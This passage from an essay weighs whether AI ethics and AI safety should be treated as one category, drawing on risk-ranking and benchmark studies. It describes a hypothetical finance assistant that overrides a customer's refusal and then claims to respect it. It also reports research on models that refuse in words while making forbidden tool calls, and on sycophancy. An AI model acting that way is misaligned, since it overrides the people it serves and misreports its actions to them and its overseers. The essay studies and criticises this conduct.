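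The company could make this explicit with two rules. One would set the release limit, and the other would require staff to reverse, explain and compensate for every override they discover, even if the customer gained from it. Porter and colleagues use a similar structure in their ethics argument, weighing risks against benefits but assessing deception and consent by different criteria.

The danger is greater if the company combines everything into one score. If a version loses one point for each refusal it overrides and ten for each bill it misses, a new version that missed ten fewer bills could override 100 more customers' refusals and score no worse. To prevent this, the company needs separate criteria for the two failures and a rule that success on one can't make up for failure on the other.

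This objection applies only to shared procedures that use a single test of what is acceptable. It is also a reason not to define a wrong as a kind of harm, since people find it easier to trade things off against each other when they share a name.

### Twenty-four risks on one scale

A safety test needs a threshold, which requires an agreed way to measure whatever it limits. People can count missed payments, but they disagree about how to measure lost autonomy or unfair treatment. Critics conclude that any limit on such harms would be arbitrary.

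Research on existing safety tests gives some support for keeping the two categories apart. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed about 210 benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI models. Only 38% based their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. About 68% tested models with isolated exchanges, so they would miss pressure that builds up over a conversation. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of people who develop safety benchmarks, explains that these tests measure qualities that depend on values and context, whereas correct answers are easier to define in tests of ability.

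Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, tried to put 24 AI risks on one scale. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. In late 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part. For each risk in their own area, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might occur over the next five years. The table shows how the scale compared different kinds of harm at its top four levels.

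| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Breach affecting up to 1 million people | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breach affecting over 1 million people | Authoritarian takeover |
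| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | Over $100 billion | Total surveillance | Global democratic collapse |

If companies and governments added no new safeguards, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, all 24 risks stayed above 5%, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentrated power.

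The experts were specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions. Some had volunteered, so they may have been unusually worried about AI. The figures are better evidence of what such specialists believe than of how likely a catastrophe is.

The ranking of the risks is also imprecise. The five with the highest average severity scored between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5. When Saeri and colleagues let every expert choose three top concerns from the whole list, no more than 26.8% of the experts chose the same risk. "Overreliance and unsafe use", the category closest to dependence, ranked eighth among these concerns but twentieth by severity.

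One possible reason is that the severity scale had no column for psychological harm or dependence. An expert who feared that millions of people would come to rely on chatbots had to express this as deaths, lost money, restricted rights or some other listed harm. The rank of manipulation also depended on how the risks were grouped. The list Saeri and colleagues used puts a system's ability to manipulate people under dangerous capabilities, which ranked near the top, and manipulation of particular victims under fraud and scams. A different grouping could have changed its rank even if the experts' views of the danger had stayed the same.

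Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not be equivalent. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. After a pilot, they also raised the lower limit for a catastrophic financial loss from $10 billion to $100 billion, partly because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year, so a loss of $50 billion falls between two levels.

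These problems are reasons not to use one ranking to decide everything, but they don't separate ethics from safety. A scale that compared only deaths with dollars would face the same problem. The experts also disagreed strongly about the chance of catastrophe from two traditional safety concerns, dangerous capabilities and AI systems that pursue their own goals, because there is no history from which to estimate either. Tests of ability have problems too. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) cites an audit of 445 of them that found weaknesses in nearly all.

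A company can also measure an ethical failure on its own. For example, it could count how often the assistant carries out a change that a customer has refused, without deciding how many such cases equal one death. Any limit on how often this may happen would still be a choice, as a speed limit is. If the company published the limit with its reasons and reviewed it each year, customers could challenge it.

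The measurement problem is therefore an argument against shared procedures that rank every harm by one severity score, and using separate criteria would largely solve it. The problem gives little reason to keep the research communities apart, since people who study bias, weapons and chatbots all need better tests.

### Who decides which influence is improper

Engineers can often agree that a burn is harmful. They have less standing to decide whether an appeal to someone's conscience is pressure or good advice, because people's answers vary with their politics, religion and upbringing. Critics of merging the two categories argue that people accountable to those affected should make such decisions, and that a safety department lacks that accountability.

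The case of the woman with the credit card shows how this can become paternalism, overriding people's choices for their own good. The company might classify her payments to her brother as a financial hazard because they keep her in debt, and treat his messages about his empty fridge as exploitation. She might say that helping him is what her money is for. The company's engineers can calculate the interest she pays, but they have no special knowledge of what a sister owes her brother. Calling the payments unsafe makes the assistant's interference look like a technical correction.

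Combining the two categories could also restrict political speech. The Delphi study's list of risks includes "inflammatory political speech" under toxic content, in the same entry as hate speech and child sexual abuse material. A company that used this entry to define unsafe output could refuse to help a customer write an angry post about the government's energy policy, and describe the refusal as technical maintenance. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of AI safety* reports that one attendee at a meeting of White House advisers feared a wide definition would mix political questions such as content moderation with non-political ones such as preventing bioweapons.

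Physical harm is easier to regulate partly because it is less controversial. Fearnley and colleagues call it politically neutral, since almost everyone agrees that injuring people is undesirable. But concentrating on physical harm still favours some people's concerns over others'. Fearnley and Habli point out that the scope of safety affects which risks get funding, whose expertise counts and what governments regulate.

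The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, asked in *Science* in 2023 on whose terms AI safety should be defined. They argued against separating ethical harms from safety failures. In a passage that Fearnley and Habli quote, they wrote that when nobody keeps powerful digital technology in check, people use it to enrich themselves and gain power, which damages democracy, social justice and human rights. They held that safe AI has to protect these as well. On their view, a narrow technical definition of safety leaves important political choices to the people who already control the technology.

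Official documents also differ on the terms. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* compares the AI Bill of Rights with SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks that the governor vetoed in 2024. It finds that they differ fundamentally on what makes an AI model safe. Letting government decide would give the answer more authority but wouldn't end the disagreement.

The best reply to the legitimacy argument is that companies already make these judgements. Someone at the finance company decided what the assistant should do when a customer refuses its advice, or trained it without deciding. Moving the decision from a safety department to an ethics department still leaves the company in charge. In the Delphi study, experts rated users and other affected people as the most vulnerable to nearly every risk, but assigned most of the responsibility for addressing the risks to developers of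 general-purpose models and to governments and regulators. Saeri and colleagues add that experts' disagreements about responsibility were largely about values, so more data won't settle them.

A company can avoid some of these judgements by protecting the customer's decision rather than the outcome. For example, it can require the assistant to carry out a customer's refusal without forming any opinion about her brother. Judgement is harder to avoid if the assistant sends her five accurate reminders of her debt, because someone has to decide whether the fifth is information or pressure. Engineers could measure how reminders affect customers' choices, and a regulator or a panel of customers could set the limit.

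Lazar's later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute proposes that ethicists identify particular hazards and opportunities that a technology creates in its social setting, instead of trying to predict the whole future. He credits researchers who warned early about discriminatory algorithms with reducing the harm those algorithms later did. The essay suggests that ethicists can share this method with engineers without giving engineers the authority to decide what counts as discrimination.

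Concern about legitimacy is a stronger objection to a single definition and a single community than to shared procedures. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that a field's boundaries influence who counts as an expert. If the two fields merged, the group with more money could therefore end up speaking for both. Separate criteria answer only part of the objection, because it also matters who writes them.

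### Reassuring words and reassuring scores

The last argument for separation is that merging the categories makes it easier to mistake ethical language or safety scores for evidence of something they don't measure. For example, the finance assistant told the woman that it respected her decision, and a reviewer who read only the conversation might have marked it as a good example of respect for autonomy.

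In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested whether models that refuse a harmful request in words also refuse it in action. They gave six leading models simulated tools in fields such as finance, education and law, then tried to persuade them to misuse the tools. They counted cases in which a model refused in its final message but had also made a forbidden *tool call*, a command a model uses to operate other software. Even when the models were instructed to check whether an action was authorised, this happened in 219 of roughly 4,500 attempts, or about 5%.

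The tests used models from around the end of 2025, and newer ones may do better. But the results also show that companies can't rely much on instructions. Rewording the instructions changed the share of runs without a forbidden call by 21 percentage points in the least affected model and 57 in the most affected. Software that blocked forbidden calls reduced leaks of personal information, but the models attempted the calls just as often.

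*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five openly available models by giving each one the same harmful requests twice, once as ordinary chat and once with tools available. Among requests that a model had refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available. The wording also differed, since the second version named the tools, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having them. Stronger safety instructions cut the rate of unsafe tool calls from 25% to 3% in one model but only from 63% to 39% in another.

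Gupta and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models, and found that a pattern of internal activity associated with refusing was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available. Restoring it prevented only some of the unsafe calls, mostly by making the model use no tool at all. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found that training a model to refuse in words sometimes reduces harmful tool calls too, but in one model it also reduced legitimate ones. The paper concludes that a written refusal doesn't prove that the model didn't make the call.

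Scores can also mislead when an improvement in ability is presented as an improvement in safety, which Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) call "safetywashing". Their paper, *Safetywashing*, compared dozens of language models on safety tests and on tests of general ability. In the table below, 100% would mean that a safety test ranked the models in the same order as general ability did, and 0% would mean no relation. A negative figure means that more capable models tended to score worse on the safety test.

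| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common false beliefs | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoids stereotypes when the facts are unclear | −37.3% |
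| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful behaviour in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't simply repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

The ETHICS test measures whether a model knows what people consider right, and more capable models know more about most things. MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure how a model tends to behave. A company could therefore release a larger model and report a better ethics score even though the model flatters its users more. Ren and colleagues warn against relying on this distinction between knowledge and behavior without checking each test, and recommend that new safety tests report their correlation with general capability.

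An improvement can be valuable even when the correlation is high. If a more capable assistant misreads fewer bills, its customers are safer. The company would be wrong only if it credited its safety work for the improvement or inferred that the assistant had become more respectful.

Later studies found a weaker connection between ability and safety. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for agents, found that the correlation between ability and misalignment scores shrank when the audit included more models. Models of similar ability scored differently on safety depending on which organisation built them, so a developer's choices seem to matter. In one test, 11 of 22 models refused every request, so the test couldn't distinguish between them. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, reports that safety-specific training reduced agents' vulnerability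 by more than general improvements in ability would predict.

Fearnley and Habli cite the safetywashing research as a reason to keep some distinction between the fields, because a company that confuses safety with other good qualities can't tell when it is trading one for another. This counts against a single definition, under which any good score could support a claim of safety, and against shared procedures that accept one test as evidence for everything.

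Keeping the categories apart wouldn't prevent the confusion. Most of the misleading scores came from tests that researchers already called safety tests, and ethicists could be just as impressed by a polite refusal. The remedy is to match each claim with evidence about that claim. To check that the assistant respects refusals, testers would have to look at the bank's record of the payment to the woman's brother rather than rely on what the assistant told her. An engineer and an ethicist could help design that check, since the engineer would know where the record is and the ethicist would know why the assistant should have accepted her refusal.
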